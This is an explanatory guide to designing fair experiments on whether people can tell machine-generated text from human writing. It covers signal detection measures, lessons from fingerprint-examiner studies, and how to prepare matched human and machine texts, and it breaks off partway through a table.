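# How to test fairly whether people can tell machine-generated text from human writing

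## What these tests ask and what makes one fair

A human detection test measures how well people can tell machine-generated text from human writing. Judges read texts or hold conversations and say whether a person or a machine produced each one. The experimenter knows the right answers and counts the errors. The machine is now nearly always a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that is trained on large amounts of text to write more of it. There are now many such tests because teachers want to know whether they can spot generated essays, and disinformation researchers want to know whether readers can spot generated news stories.

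Results from these tests differ widely. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that readers of news fragments performed near chance. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, measured about 59% accuracy across ten genres. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, reported 87.6% accuracy for 19 judges who study or work with language models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, selected a panel of five heavy users whose majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles.

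All four figures could be right. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, call the experiments in this field "incomparable in almost every aspect" because they differ in purpose, genre, language, model and population, and in whether judges see texts one at a time or in pairs.

### How varied the designs are

In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to recognise generated text, images or voices. The studies had between 2 and 600 judges, and accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%. The lowest score came from 20 university language instructors looking at translations into Arabic, and the highest came from two expert poets who each picked out a generated poem.

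Results also vary widely within a single genre. Three of the studies used personal statements by applicants for medical training. Two raters from a physical-therapy programme spotted the generated statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, 17 medical-school admissions readers were 56% accurate, and eight spine-surgery faculty and fellows could not tell the difference. Instructions also affect accuracy. In an experiment with live conversations, judges warned beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who weren't warned.

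Ramos thought the designs too different to pool, but still concluded that people in general do not reliably beat chance. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because Ramos calculated each study's margin of error from the number of judges and ignored how many texts each judge read. The physical-therapy study had only two raters, so its margin is very wide and its result is classed as not reliably different from guessing, even though the raters were almost never wrong. The original researchers' conclusions are also inconsistent. Some doubted that people can tell after measuring accuracies as high as 67%, while others thought people can tell after measuring 61%. The sample also has gaps, since Ramos searched a single database, screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, and included none of the four studies with which the disagreement above began.

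### Three claims behind one headline

"Humans cannot tell" can mean that typical readers cannot tell, that even the best readers cannot, or that there is no difference that a person or anything else could use to tell. The third claim implies the second, and the second implies the first, but the reverse is not true. Testing each claim requires different judges.

An experimenter studying typical readers has to sample the people who normally read that kind of text, such as news readers for news and teachers for essays. Keen volunteers who have spent months using chatbots would bias that sample, but they are the people to recruit for a study of the best readers. One judge who is consistently right on new texts is enough to refute the claim that nobody can tell, whatever the average reader scores. Wang and colleagues state that they wanted to measure the upper bound of human ability, so they deliberately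 excluded lay readers.

The two answers can differ for the very same texts. In the first experiment by Russell and colleagues, judges who seldom or never wrote with language models called 57% of the machine articles machine-written, and about 52% of the human ones, which is close to coin-flipping. The experienced users called 93% of the machine articles machine-written and about 3% of the human ones. (There were only four inexperienced judges, too few to stand for the public.)

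If human judges can tell machine text from human writing, the two must differ in some usable way, but if they fail, such a difference may still exist, because a program may find what readers miss. Kalashnikova and colleagues ran two automatic detectors on texts from the distribution that people had judged with 59% accuracy, and the detectors reached 88%. In the 2026 study *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models*, a simple statistical model received only the rates at which certain linguistic features occur in a document. It sorted student reports, expert papers and machine text with 99.46% accuracy, and misclassified none of the roughly 170 student reports in the test set as machine writing. The study covered one kind of writing, and the model had labelled examples to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about other genres. It does show that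 a lot of usable difference can remain in prose that many readers would find unremarkable.

### Four outcomes and two definitions

A single judgment can turn out in four ways.

| | Judge says "machine" | Judge says "human" |
|---|---|---|
| **A machine wrote it** | Hit | Miss |
| **A person wrote it** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of machine texts that a judge calls machine-written. The false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that the judge wrongly calls machine-written. Accuracy combines the judge's results on both kinds of text, weighted by the base rate, which is the share of test items that are machine-written. (An item is whatever the judge sees at one time, whether a text, a pair of texts or a conversation.) A judge who answers "machine" every time without reading has an accuracy of 50% at a base rate of 50%, and 98% at a base rate of 98%. In both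 cases the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are 100%, and because they are equal, they show that the judge isn't telling the two kinds of text apart. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, uses the two rates to calculate one number for the judge's ability and another for the judge's bias toward either answer.

This counting requires ground truth. OSAC's *Human Factors in Validation and Performance Testing of Forensic Science* (2020), a guide from the American committees that help develop forensic standards, defines ground truth as where an item actually came from. For text, this means a record of who or what wrote each item that does not depend on the judges. An experimenter who generates the machine texts has such a record for them. There is usually no such record for an anonymous review posted online last month, and agreement among ten judges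 can't replace it.

### To whom a test can be unfair

A test can be unfair to the model if the human items are long reported articles and the machine items are short summaries, because judges can sort them by length without considering the writing. Russell and colleagues guarded against this by giving each human article a machine counterpart with the same title, subtitle and target length. A test can also favour the model. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites work by Köbis and Mossink in which detection depended on whether the researchers had hand-picked the machine's outputs or drawn them at random. If an experimenter shows only the best of many outputs, the test measures human selection as well as the model's writing.

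False alarms harm human writers. Milička and colleagues give the example of an overconfident teacher who accuses an honest student of using generated text. In their own study, judges who got no feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Some writers are more likely to be accused than others, because the inexperienced judges in the study by Russell and colleagues tended to attribute any neutral tone to a machine and also took fancy words as a sign of one. A public test run by Lancaster University (2026) found a mean accuracy of 64.8% on hotel reviews, across 7,066 sets of answers. The organisers warn that at this level "it looks AI-generated" is no proof. A test that reports only overall accuracy leaves out how often judges mistake human writing for generated text, which is the figure that matters most to an accused writer.

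A test can also be unfair to the judges if the items give them too little to go on. In Wang and colleagues' study, the judge who saw single tweets in Arabic dialects was right 50.1% of the time, while several judges who saw pairs of news articles made no errors. A tweet may be too short to judge. Judges may also have no reason to try. Russell and colleagues asked for a written explanation of every answer, partly because crowdworkers in an earlier project had "read" long texts in a matter of seconds. When judges don't read the texts, a score near 50% reflects the pay or the instructions rather than their ability to tell the texts apart.

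People who see only a study's headline figure don't learn how the test was set up. In the experiment by Loth and colleagues, about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, and the judges did not know it. That mix was reasonable for comparing six models with one another, which was the stated focus, but it is a poor basis for the paper's broad conclusion that "humans cannot reliably tell", because the test included very little human writing for comparison. The reported counts are also inconsistent. If 1,054 participants had each judged at least five fragments, there would have been more than 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318.

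### What forensic testing has to offer

Fingerprint examiners have faced similar questions for longer, and with more at stake. *How to make better forensic decisions* (Albright, 2022) describes much forensic work as a trained observer comparing a mark from a crime scene with a sample from a suspected source and deciding whether the two share an origin. A reader deciding whether a person or a machine wrote an essay also judges its source from its patterns. In both cases, an experimenter can prepare items whose source is certain, and errors hurt someone. However, the examiner can compare the mark with the suspect's print, while the reader of a single text has only a memory of how models tend to write.

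In 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an American with no connection to the Madrid train bombings, because its examiners had wrongly matched a fingerprint from the bombings to him. An FBI committee later called for black-box testing, according to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022). A black-box study gives examiners items with known answers and counts their errors without asking how they decided, so it tests the combined effect of their training, experience, method and equipment.

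Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues ran the study that followed, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). Their 169 examiners had a median of ten years' experience. Each examiner compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print (the accidental and often smudged kind found at crime scenes) and a print from a known finger. Both prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in the other 224. To make the non-matching pairs hard, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for close lookalikes. Examiners first decided whether the latent print was good enough to use, and then whether the prints matched, did not match, or the comparison was inconclusive.

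The examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a true match in 7.5% of comparisons of matching prints, and 85% of them did so at least once. If declaring a match corresponds to calling a text machine-generated, the first rate is the false-alarm rate and the second is the rate of outright misses. The other 92.5% of comparisons of matching prints were not all hits, because examiners could also answer "inconclusive". The difference between the two error rates is partly deliberate, since examiners work in a culture that regards a false match as the worse mistake.

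The 7.5% is the share of matching pairs that examiners ruled out. The National Institute of Justice misstates it, saying that examiners who ruled out a match were wrong nearly 8 times in 100. In Ulery and colleagues' data, about 11% of decisions to rule out a match were wrong, and that percentage would change with the mix of pairs in the test. Someone who takes a 5% false-alarm rate to mean that an accused student has a 5% chance of being innocent makes the same mistake.

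A later study shows how much one judge can affect an average. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (Hicklin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 156 examiners who were each given 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs. The examiners were not told the proportion, as To and Cuellar note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (2026). False matches made up 0.2% of responses to non-matching pairs, and one examiner made most of them. Wrong exclusions made up 4.2% of responses to matching pairs. The total behind that 4.2% includes prints that examiners had set aside as unusable, while the 2011 figure of 7.5% leaves them out. Counted the same way, the 2011 figure is 5.3%.

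A black-box study estimates how often a group of examiners errs, while a proficiency test checks whether a working examiner meets a standard. OSAC (2025), following an international standard, defines a proficiency test as an evaluation against criteria set in advance, using comparisons between laboratories. A university that wants to know how often its lecturers misjudge essays needs a black-box study. To decide whether a particular lecturer should sit on a misconduct panel, it needs something closer to a proficiency test, with the pass mark fixed before anyone sees the answers.

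Either sort of test can be declared, so that examiners know about it, or blind, with the test items disguised as ordinary work. Blind testing gives a more accurate picture, according to OSAC, because people behave differently when they know they are being tested. But it is hard to make test items that nobody recognises as tests. Ulery and colleagues thought a blind test would have been ideal but impractical across so many laboratories. Their examiners, most of them volunteers, all knew they were taking part in a study.

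## Separating a judge's ability from a judge's bias

Two readers can be equally good at telling generated text from human writing and still get different scores, because one says "machine" at the slightest suspicion and the other only when nearly certain. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) uses the example of factory inspectors to show why signal detection theory separates ability from bias. Inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to report faults they can still see. Correcting that reluctance would not help inspectors whose eyes had tired. A teacher halfway through a pile of essays could likewise have become less able to recognize generated text or less willing to report it.

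### Two curves and a cut-off

The theory assumes that each text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is, and that a single number can represent the strength of that impression. Both human and machine texts vary on this scale; some human texts are quirky, for example, while others are formulaic. The theory also assumes that the impressions from human texts form a bell curve (a normal distribution), and that those from machine texts form another of the same width but with a higher mean. Where the curves overlap, some human texts seem more machine-like than some machine texts.

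The judge picks a cut-off and says "machine" whenever a text seems more machine-like than that. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but also fewer hits. Albright compares this with feeling for a vibrating phone. Someone expecting an important call reacts to the faintest buzz, while someone who hates interruptions waits for a definite one, even though their sense of touch may be equally good.

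Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the means of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of a bell curve's width. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the means to the cut-off. A judge with a c of zero favors neither answer, and one with a positive c needs more evidence before saying "machine".

We can't observe the curves directly, but we can use the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F to find where the cut-off falls on each one. To do this, we use a function called z. For any proportion p, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with that proportion of the area to its left. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Excel's NORMSINV function calculates z.

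Put the mean of the human curve at 0, the mean of the machine curve at d', and the cut-off at k. The false-alarm rate is the area of the human curve above k, which makes k equal to −z(F). The hit rate is the area of the machine curve above k, which makes z(H) equal to d' − k. Combining the two gives

d' = z(H) − z(F)

The midpoint lies at d'/2, and subtracting it from k gives

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

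A judge who calls 80% of machine texts and 40% of human texts machine-written has a d' of about 1.10 and a c of about −0.29, since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253. The means of the judge's impressions of machine and human texts are therefore a little over one standard deviation apart, and the negative c shows that the judge leans toward answering "machine".

Studies define c differently, so it helps to check the definition before comparing their results. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that some researchers drop the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of c's sign. In the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy measures the cut-off from the mean of the lower curve instead of the midpoint, which gives the same judge a c of +0.25.

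Russell and colleagues tested two groups of readers whose results illustrate the scale. The inexperienced readers had a d' of about 0.1, and the experienced readers had a d' of about 3.4. Neither group strongly favored one answer (c was about −0.1 and 0.2, respectively), so nearly all of the difference between them is in ability.

### Why percent correct misleads

The three invented judges below have the same d' but different cut-offs. The last three columns show how often each would be right if machine texts made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the test.

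| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Correct at 20% | Correct at 50% | Correct at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.1 | −0.3 | 64% | 70% | 76% |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Cautious | 0.33 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 82% | 64% | 45% |

The cautious judge ranks first when the test contains few machine texts and last when it contains many. In the latter case, the judge scores below 50%, which a careless reader could mistake for worse than guessing. An even split doesn't fully solve the problem, because the cautious judge still scores several points below two other people of equal ability.

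Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate is no better. That ratio is 2 for the suspicious judge and 5.5 for the cautious one.

Averaging hit and false-alarm rates across judges can also hide ability. The suspicious and the cautious judge have a mean hit rate of 0.565 and a mean false-alarm rate of 0.23. These give a d' of 0.9, which is lower than either judge's own. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise pooling answers only from people with similar ability and similar bias. If each judge has read enough texts, it is safer to calculate d' for each one and then average the results.

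### Perfect scores

The formula gives no finite result for a judge who makes no errors of one kind, because z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. A judge who catches all 30 machine texts in a test would probably miss one if the test went on long enough.

The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 each to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the numbers of machine texts and human texts. For a judge with 30 hits out of 30 and no false alarms in 30, the hit rate becomes 30.5/31, or 0.984, and the false-alarm rate becomes 0.5/31, or 0.016. Their z values are 2.14 and −2.14, so d' is about 4.3.

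The corrected d' for a perfect score depends heavily on the length of the test. It is 3.4 with 10 texts of each kind and 5.2 with 100 of each, so we can learn little about who is better by comparing perfect scorers from tests of different lengths.

Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear correction with a common alternative that changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1, by half a trial. He simulated judges whose true d' was known. For a true d' of 3, a false-alarm rate of 5% and 100 trials, the average estimate was 2.98 with the log-linear correction and 3.12 with the alternative. In all his simulations, the log-linear average was too low, while the alternative's could be too high or too low. Underestimating d' is less of a concern when a study claims that people can tell the texts apart than when it claims they can't.

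Both corrections did worse with fewer trials and with extreme cut-offs. When simulated judges with a true d' of 1 said "yes" to 95% of the items that called for "no", the alternative correction gave an average d' of only 0.56 after 100 trials. Advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to every judge, including those without extreme scores, so that all results get the same treatment.

No correction can make up for a test that is far too short. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, had 786 people work on tasks in three-member text-chat groups and then say whether each teammate was a person or an AI. They calculated a d' for every participant, found the values clustered around zero, and concluded that the poor average did not hide a minority of good detectors. The study gives good evidence about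 the average but hardly any about individuals, because each participant judged only two teammates. Under the log-linear correction, a participant with one AI and one human teammate could get a d' of at most 1.35, by identifying both correctly. Participants whose teammates were both human, or both AI, supplied no data for one of the two rates used to calculate d'.

### Confidence ratings and the ROC curve

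A yes-or-no answer shows only which side of the cut-off an impression fell on. Asking how sure the judge is yields several cut-offs from one sitting. Suppose that a judge reads 100 machine texts and 100 human texts and rates them like this:

| Rating | Machine texts | Human texts |
|---|---|---|
| Surely machine | 33 | 6 |
| Probably machine | 47 | 34 |
| Probably human | 15 | 30 |
| Surely human | 5 | 30 |

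If the experimenter counts only "surely machine" as an accusation, the hit rate is 33% and the false-alarm rate 6%, the same as for the cautious judge above. Counting "probably machine" as well gives 80% and 40%, the rates of the suspicious judge. Counting everything except "surely human" gives 95% and 70%. All three pairs have a d' of about 1.1.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the judge never says "machine", to the top right, where the judge always does. The curve for a judge who is only guessing follows the diagonal between these corners, and a better judge's curve bends further toward the top left.

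The area under the curve, AUC, is the chance that the judge rates a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human text. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The theory predicts that the same judge's accuracy in a forced choice between one text of each kind will equal the AUC. In the example, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.76, and fitting a smooth curve that assumes normal distributions gives 0.78. Stanislaw and Todorov note that straight lines generally underestimate the area. When the two bell curves have equal width, d' equals √2 × z(AUC).

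Confidence ratings can reveal an ability that yes-or-no answers miss. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had four commercial language models judge short German chat messages, some written by students and others by two of the same models. None of the four called more than 16% of the machine messages machine-written, but the confidence ratings of one, Claude Opus 4.6, gave an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90, depending on the wording of the question. It separated the two kinds of message fairly well but leaned very strongly toward answering "human". In a separate experiment, human readers of the messages reached an AUC of 0.82.

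The smallest of the four models had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which corresponds to a negative d'. Laubrock points out that bias cannot explain this, because a lean toward "human" shifts the cut-off equally for all texts and does not change their order. Stanislaw and Todorov list two harmless causes, chance and judges who mix up the answer buttons. The remaining possibility is that the judge notices a real difference between human and machine text but attributes it to the wrong source.

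Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, caught a judge doing this. They showed pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model, to human judges and to the models themselves. When GPT-4 had to pick the human answer, its d' was −1.11. It took longer answers to be human, although its own answers were the longer ones. People scored 1.10 on the same task, and 0.27 after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4 as the writer. When the task was to pick the machine's answer, people's d' fell from 1.36 to 0.77. (In a forced choice, c describes a lean toward the first or second answer, and not toward "human" or "machine".)

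AUC averages over every possible cut-off, including those with false-alarm rates no school could accept. A study of classroom accusations should therefore report AUC together with the hit and false-alarm rates at the cut-off its judges used.

### When the two curves differ in width

If one curve is wider than the other, d' changes with the cut-off even when the judge and the texts stay the same. The widths could easily differ for text, because essays from one model and one prompt may resemble one another more than essays by fifty students do.

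Suppose the machine curve is half as wide as the human curve and its mean is one human standard deviation higher. A judge who puts the cut-off at the human mean gets 98% hits and 50% false alarms, for a d' of 2.0. Moving the cut-off to the machine mean gives 50% and 16%, for a d' of 1.0. Moving it up by another half of a human standard deviation gives 16% and 7%, for a d' of 0.5. If a penalty for false alarms pushed judges from the first cut-off to the third, d' would drop by three-quarters, and the experimenter might conclude that the penalty had made them worse at telling the texts apart when only the cut-off had moved.

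Yes-or-no answers can't expose this, because some pair of equal curves will fit any single hit rate and false-alarm rate. Ratings can. The experimenter plots z(H) against z(F) for each cut-off on the rating scale. If the curves are normal, the points lie near a straight line, and its slope is the standard deviation of the human curve divided by that of the machine curve. Equal widths give a slope of 1, and the example gives a slope of 2. Stanislaw and Todorov then calculate the area from the line:

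AUC = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²))

Here Φ reverses z by turning a point on the standard bell curve back into a share. The example has an intercept of 2, so the AUC is 0.81 wherever the judge puts the cut-off.

Curves with unequal spreads also cross twice, and Landy shows that an ideal judge would then need two cut-offs. In the example, a text that is more than about 2.3 standard deviations above the human mean on the machine-likeness scale is again more likely to be human, because the human curve has the longer tail.

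### Where the cut-off should be

A judge's bias toward one answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the best cut-off for calling a text machine-generated depends on how common machine texts are and how serious each kind of error is. Landy derives the best cut-off from these two factors.

Let p be the base rate. For a given impression, the likelihood ratio is the height of the machine curve at that point divided by the height of the human curve. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a machine wrote the text are the likelihood ratio times p/(1 − p). If a machine did write it, a judge who says "machine" instead of "human" gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If a person wrote it, the judge gives up the value of a correct rejection and pays the cost of a false alarm. Saying "machine" is therefore worthwhile on average when the likelihood ratio exceeds

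β = [(1 − p)/p] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line. At a distance c from the midpoint it equals c × d'. The best criterion is therefore

c = ln(β) / d'

When half the texts are machine-written and both kinds of error matter equally, β is 1 and the best c is 0. The cautious judge in the first table, whose c is 1.0, would have the best cut-off if β were 3. That would be true, for example, in a test where three in four texts were human-written and both kinds of error mattered equally.

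Because d' is in the denominator, poor judges should be more biased than good ones. With a β of 3 and a d' of 0.1, the best c is about 11, which means answering "human" every time, because someone who can barely tell the texts apart does best by choosing the more common kind.

β is a poor measure of bias when d' is small. It equals e raised to the power c × d', so it is close to 1 when d' is close to zero, even if judges are clearly biased. Yan and colleagues report a d' of 0.117 and a β of 1.065, which they describe as a slight tendency to say "human". But their participants called only 32% of AI teammates and 28% of human teammates AI, which gives a c of about 0.54, a clear bias. Participants could also answer "not sure", but leaving those answers out still gives a c of about 0.37. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many researchers now prefer c because it doesn't change when d' does.

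An experimenter can test the theory by changing the base rate or the payoffs. This gives judges a reason to move the cut-off but doesn't change the texts, so c should change and d' should stay the same. If d' also changes, the curves may differ in width, or the judges may be reading differently. For example, higher pay could make them read more carefully, which would be a real gain in ability.

People tend to move the cut-off in the right direction, but by less than the formula gives. Landy suggests this may be because people misjudge probabilities, or because the impressions don't follow a normal distribution, in which case the move given by the formula is too large. People's cut-offs also drift during a session, although they are fixed in the standard theory.

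Laubrock used the prediction to test whether the theory described language models acting as judges. He told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were machine-written. An ideal judge would give every text 16 times higher odds of being machine-written when told 80% than when told 20%. Models that had only been through initial training on large amounts of text shifted their odds by less than that, as people do. Most of the versions that developers had trained further into assistants shifted them by more.

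### Fingerprint experts and novices

Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, tested how these measures behave on real decisions. They recruited 44 practising fingerprint examiners and 44 novices matched by age, gender and education. Each examiner and their matched novice compared the same 24 pairs of prints, drawn at random from a pool of 48 very hard pairs, so neither group could get an easier set. About half the pairs came from the same finger. Participants rated each pair from 1 (sure different) to 12 (sure same), and the researchers counted ratings of 7 and above as "same".

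| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs called "same" (hit rate) | 77% | 70% |
| Non-matching pairs called "different" | 88% | 48% |
| Percent correct | 83% | 59% |
| d' from the pooled answers | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| c from the pooled answers | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Forensic researchers call the first row sensitivity, a name also used for d', which is a different measure. They call the second row specificity, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. On matching pairs, the examiners scored only seven points higher than people with no training. Nearly all of their advantage came from non-matching pairs, which novices called "same" more than half the time. A study that showed judges only machine-written text could miss expertise in the same way.

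Robson and colleagues then simulated several altered versions of the experiment, 100 times each. In one set of versions, they made the examiners more or less willing to say "same" by moving their average ratings up or down in half-point steps. The examiners beat the novices on every measure in every version. The gaps in d' and A', which estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of rates, changed least. Percent correct slightly understated the gap as the bias grew, and the examiners' AUC rose slightly as they became more cautious. The researchers acknowledge that their shifts may have been too mild to distort the results much.

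Changing the base rate mattered more. The researchers varied the number of matching pairs from 3 to 21 out of 24. The examiners' lead over the novices in percent correct shrank sharply when most pairs matched and grew when most did not. At the rates in the table, with 21 matching pairs, the examiners would be right about 78% of the time and the novices 67%, a gap of 11 points. With 3 matching pairs, the figures would be 87% and 51%, a gap of 36 points. d', A' and AUC hardly moved, although the estimates became noisier at the extremes, where a hit rate or false-alarm rate was based on only three pairs.

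The simulated participants kept the same habits whatever the mix of items, but real participants may notice the mix and adjust. The simulations therefore show which measures still work when a test is unbalanced, but not how people behave in such a test. Robson and colleagues recommend roughly equal numbers of each kind of item. They also recommend choosing the measure, and any correction for extreme scores, before looking at the data, because researchers who choose afterwards can pick whichever gives the more attractive result.

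## Preparing the human and machine texts

A high d' shows only that a judge could separate two sets of texts, so the experimenter has to make sure the sets differ in little besides authorship.

### Choosing the kind of writing

The experimenter should decide who writes the texts, for whom, at what length and under what conditions. A category such as "essays" is too broad, because students write differently by hand in an exam than at home over two weeks, and a model may imitate one kind of essay better than the other. The experimenter should then limit the conclusions to the kind of writing tested.

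Results from one kind of text may not carry over to others because the signs of machine writing can reverse. Laubrock paired machine texts with three sets of human texts in German: students' chat messages, local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. He trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of language models as they processed newspaper text, and these classifiers distinguished human from machine articles well. For three of the models, he then applied the classifiers unchanged to the chat messages, where they tended to rank the human messages as more machine-like (d' was about −0.5). A reader who has learned to spot generated news could make the same mistake with chat messages.

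### Making sure the human texts are human

The simplest way to keep machine-generated text out of the human sample is to use older texts. *LLM or Human?* used abstracts of machine-learning papers from October 2019 to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) tested 126 Czech speakers on nonsense verse and modern poetry. The human-written nonsense verse came from three poets who died between 1969 and 1975, so no language model can have helped. The modern poems came from the last ten years of a magazine, a period that extends more than two years past ChatGPT's release. The risk that a model helped write some of them is probably small, but an earlier cut-off would have removed it.

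Judges may already know old texts. *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020) compared poems by famous writers with machine poems, and judges who could name the poets were better at picking out the human poem, perhaps partly because they remembered it. *LLM or Human?* dropped two responses from people who recognized the paper. Models may also have trained on old texts, which is a reason to check their output for copied passages. Laubrock's newspaper articles had, as far as he knows, never been available in digital form, so it is unlikely that any model had trained on them.

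Researchers can instead collect new texts under supervision, in a room without chatbots or on a computer that logs each keystroke. People may write less naturally there, but without supervision researchers have to trust that participants wrote the texts themselves. Laubrock's chat messages came from students in a psychology lab course, who wrote up to five each. He checked that every human message matched a student's submission word for word, but he acknowledges that nobody can determine whether some students used AI to write them.

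We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that a share q of the supposedly human texts came from a machine and look just like the test's machine texts. Judges can only guess between those two groups, so

measured AUC = (1 − q) × true AUC + q × 0.5

Human readers of Laubrock's messages had an AUC of 0.82. If the students secretly used a chatbot to write one in ten of their messages, the readers' true AUC was about 0.86. If they used it for three in ten, the true AUC was about 0.96. Such contamination makes readers look worse than they are, because the experimenter counts their correct suspicions as false alarms.

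### Matching the texts and removing giveaways

To match their human and machine texts, Marklová and colleagues cut real poems at a natural break, asked GPT-4.5 to write one more stanza for each, and paired it with the poet's own next stanza. No judge saw both stanzas in a pair, since a guess about one could influence the guess about the other. Judges were right 45.8% of the time.

Human and machine news articles also need to contain the same facts, because a model given only a headline may invent names or stay vague. Laubrock had one model list the names, places, dates and numbers in each newspaper article, along with its length and number of paragraphs. A second model then wrote a new article of the same length using all those facts. This method suits a test about journalists who give a chatbot their notes. In a test about fabricated news, the experimenter should leave invented names in,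 because readers would encounter them in such articles.

It is fair to remove a cue if it comes from the way the experimenter produced or copied the texts and would disappear in ordinary use. In *LLM or Human?*, the model sometimes spelled out "beta" where the paper would print the Greek letter. One of the researchers corrected such typesetting errors by hand, and the team kept the collection to 150 papers to make this feasible. It is also fair to remove an opening line such as "Certainly, here is your essay" if the test is about students who read their work before handing it in.

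Other cues come from how people and models actually write. Students typing in a hurry make mistakes that chatbots rarely make, and an experimenter who corrects the students' spelling removes a clue that a teacher would have. The test then measures whether people can tell the texts apart without that clue, which is reasonable to study as long as the experimenter reports it. Marklová and colleagues left in a revealing mistake by the model, which wrote a rhyming continuation of a human's free-verse poem about a jellyfish museum.

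Length is harder to classify because, although a model's usual length is a real habit, anyone can change it by asking for a shorter text. Laubrock's human and machine messages differed considerably in length, so he cut all of them to their first 25 words and discarded any that were shorter. That removed the cue, but it also means the AUC of 0.82 describes how well people judge the openings of fairly long chat messages. Setting a target length in advance discards less text. In Köbis and Mossink's first experiment, human writers and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, continued the same two opening lines. The human poems had a median of 37 words and the machine poems 40, and both typically ran to eight lines.

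If it isn't clear whether a cue should be removed, the experimenter can prepare one version of the test with the cue and one without it, and assign judges to them at random. The difference in d' between the two versions then shows how much the judges relied on the cue.

A simple classifier can also help find giveaways before judges see the texts. One of Laubrock's classifiers used only 14 surface statistics, including text length, sentence length and punctuation. If such a classifier can sort the texts, judges may be able to use the same cues. A classifier that relies on vocabulary is less of a concern, because word choice is part of writing. Word frequencies alone separated Laubrock's newspaper and textbook texts almost perfectly, even though he had matched the newspaper articles in length and facts.

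### How much effort goes into the machine texts

The same model can produce very different texts depending on whether someone gives it a single plain prompt or spends an afternoon prompting it, choosing among its outputs and revising them. An experiment can legitimately test either, but the effort is one of its conditions, and the results apply only to the level of effort tested.

Marklová and colleagues deliberately put little effort into generating their poems. Apart from telling the model that it was a proficient Czech poet, they only asked it for another stanza, and they used whatever came back. They wanted the sort of text that people will post online in bulk with little work, and they say that more effort could have produced better poems.

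Laubrock's chat messages show how to raise the effort in steps. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote messages on the students' topics. The plain prompt asked for a natural, spontaneous message to a group chat of friends or family. A second prompt added other messages by the same student as examples of style. In the last step, the models revised these messages after students had pointed out what still sounded artificial. Laubrock kept the unrevised versions, so he could measure how the revision affected the language models he used as judges. It changed their AUC by no more than 0.04 in either direction. This is weak evidence about human readers, who judged these messages much better than most of the models did.

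*Creating a digital poet* (2026) put a model through a poetry workshop before testing it. After the workshop, the model wrote 30 poems from a plain request. Fifty readers, all humanities students or graduates, each judged three of its poems and three by established poets. They called 48% of the machine poems and 46% of the human poems machine-written, for a d' of about 0.05. The result is weak evidence of what the same model would write without the workshop for someone who simply asked for a poem.

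Choosing the best of several outputs also takes effort, which is easy to overlook because nobody changes a word. Köbis and Mossink measured the effect of this selection in their second experiment. They gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and it produced several continuations of each. One group of judges saw the continuations the researchers picked as best, while the other saw continuations drawn at random from the same outputs. Each judge read ten pairs of poems, each with one human and one machine poem, and had to say which was which.

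| Machine poems | Judges | Correct out of 10 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 89 | 6.55 | 0.56 |
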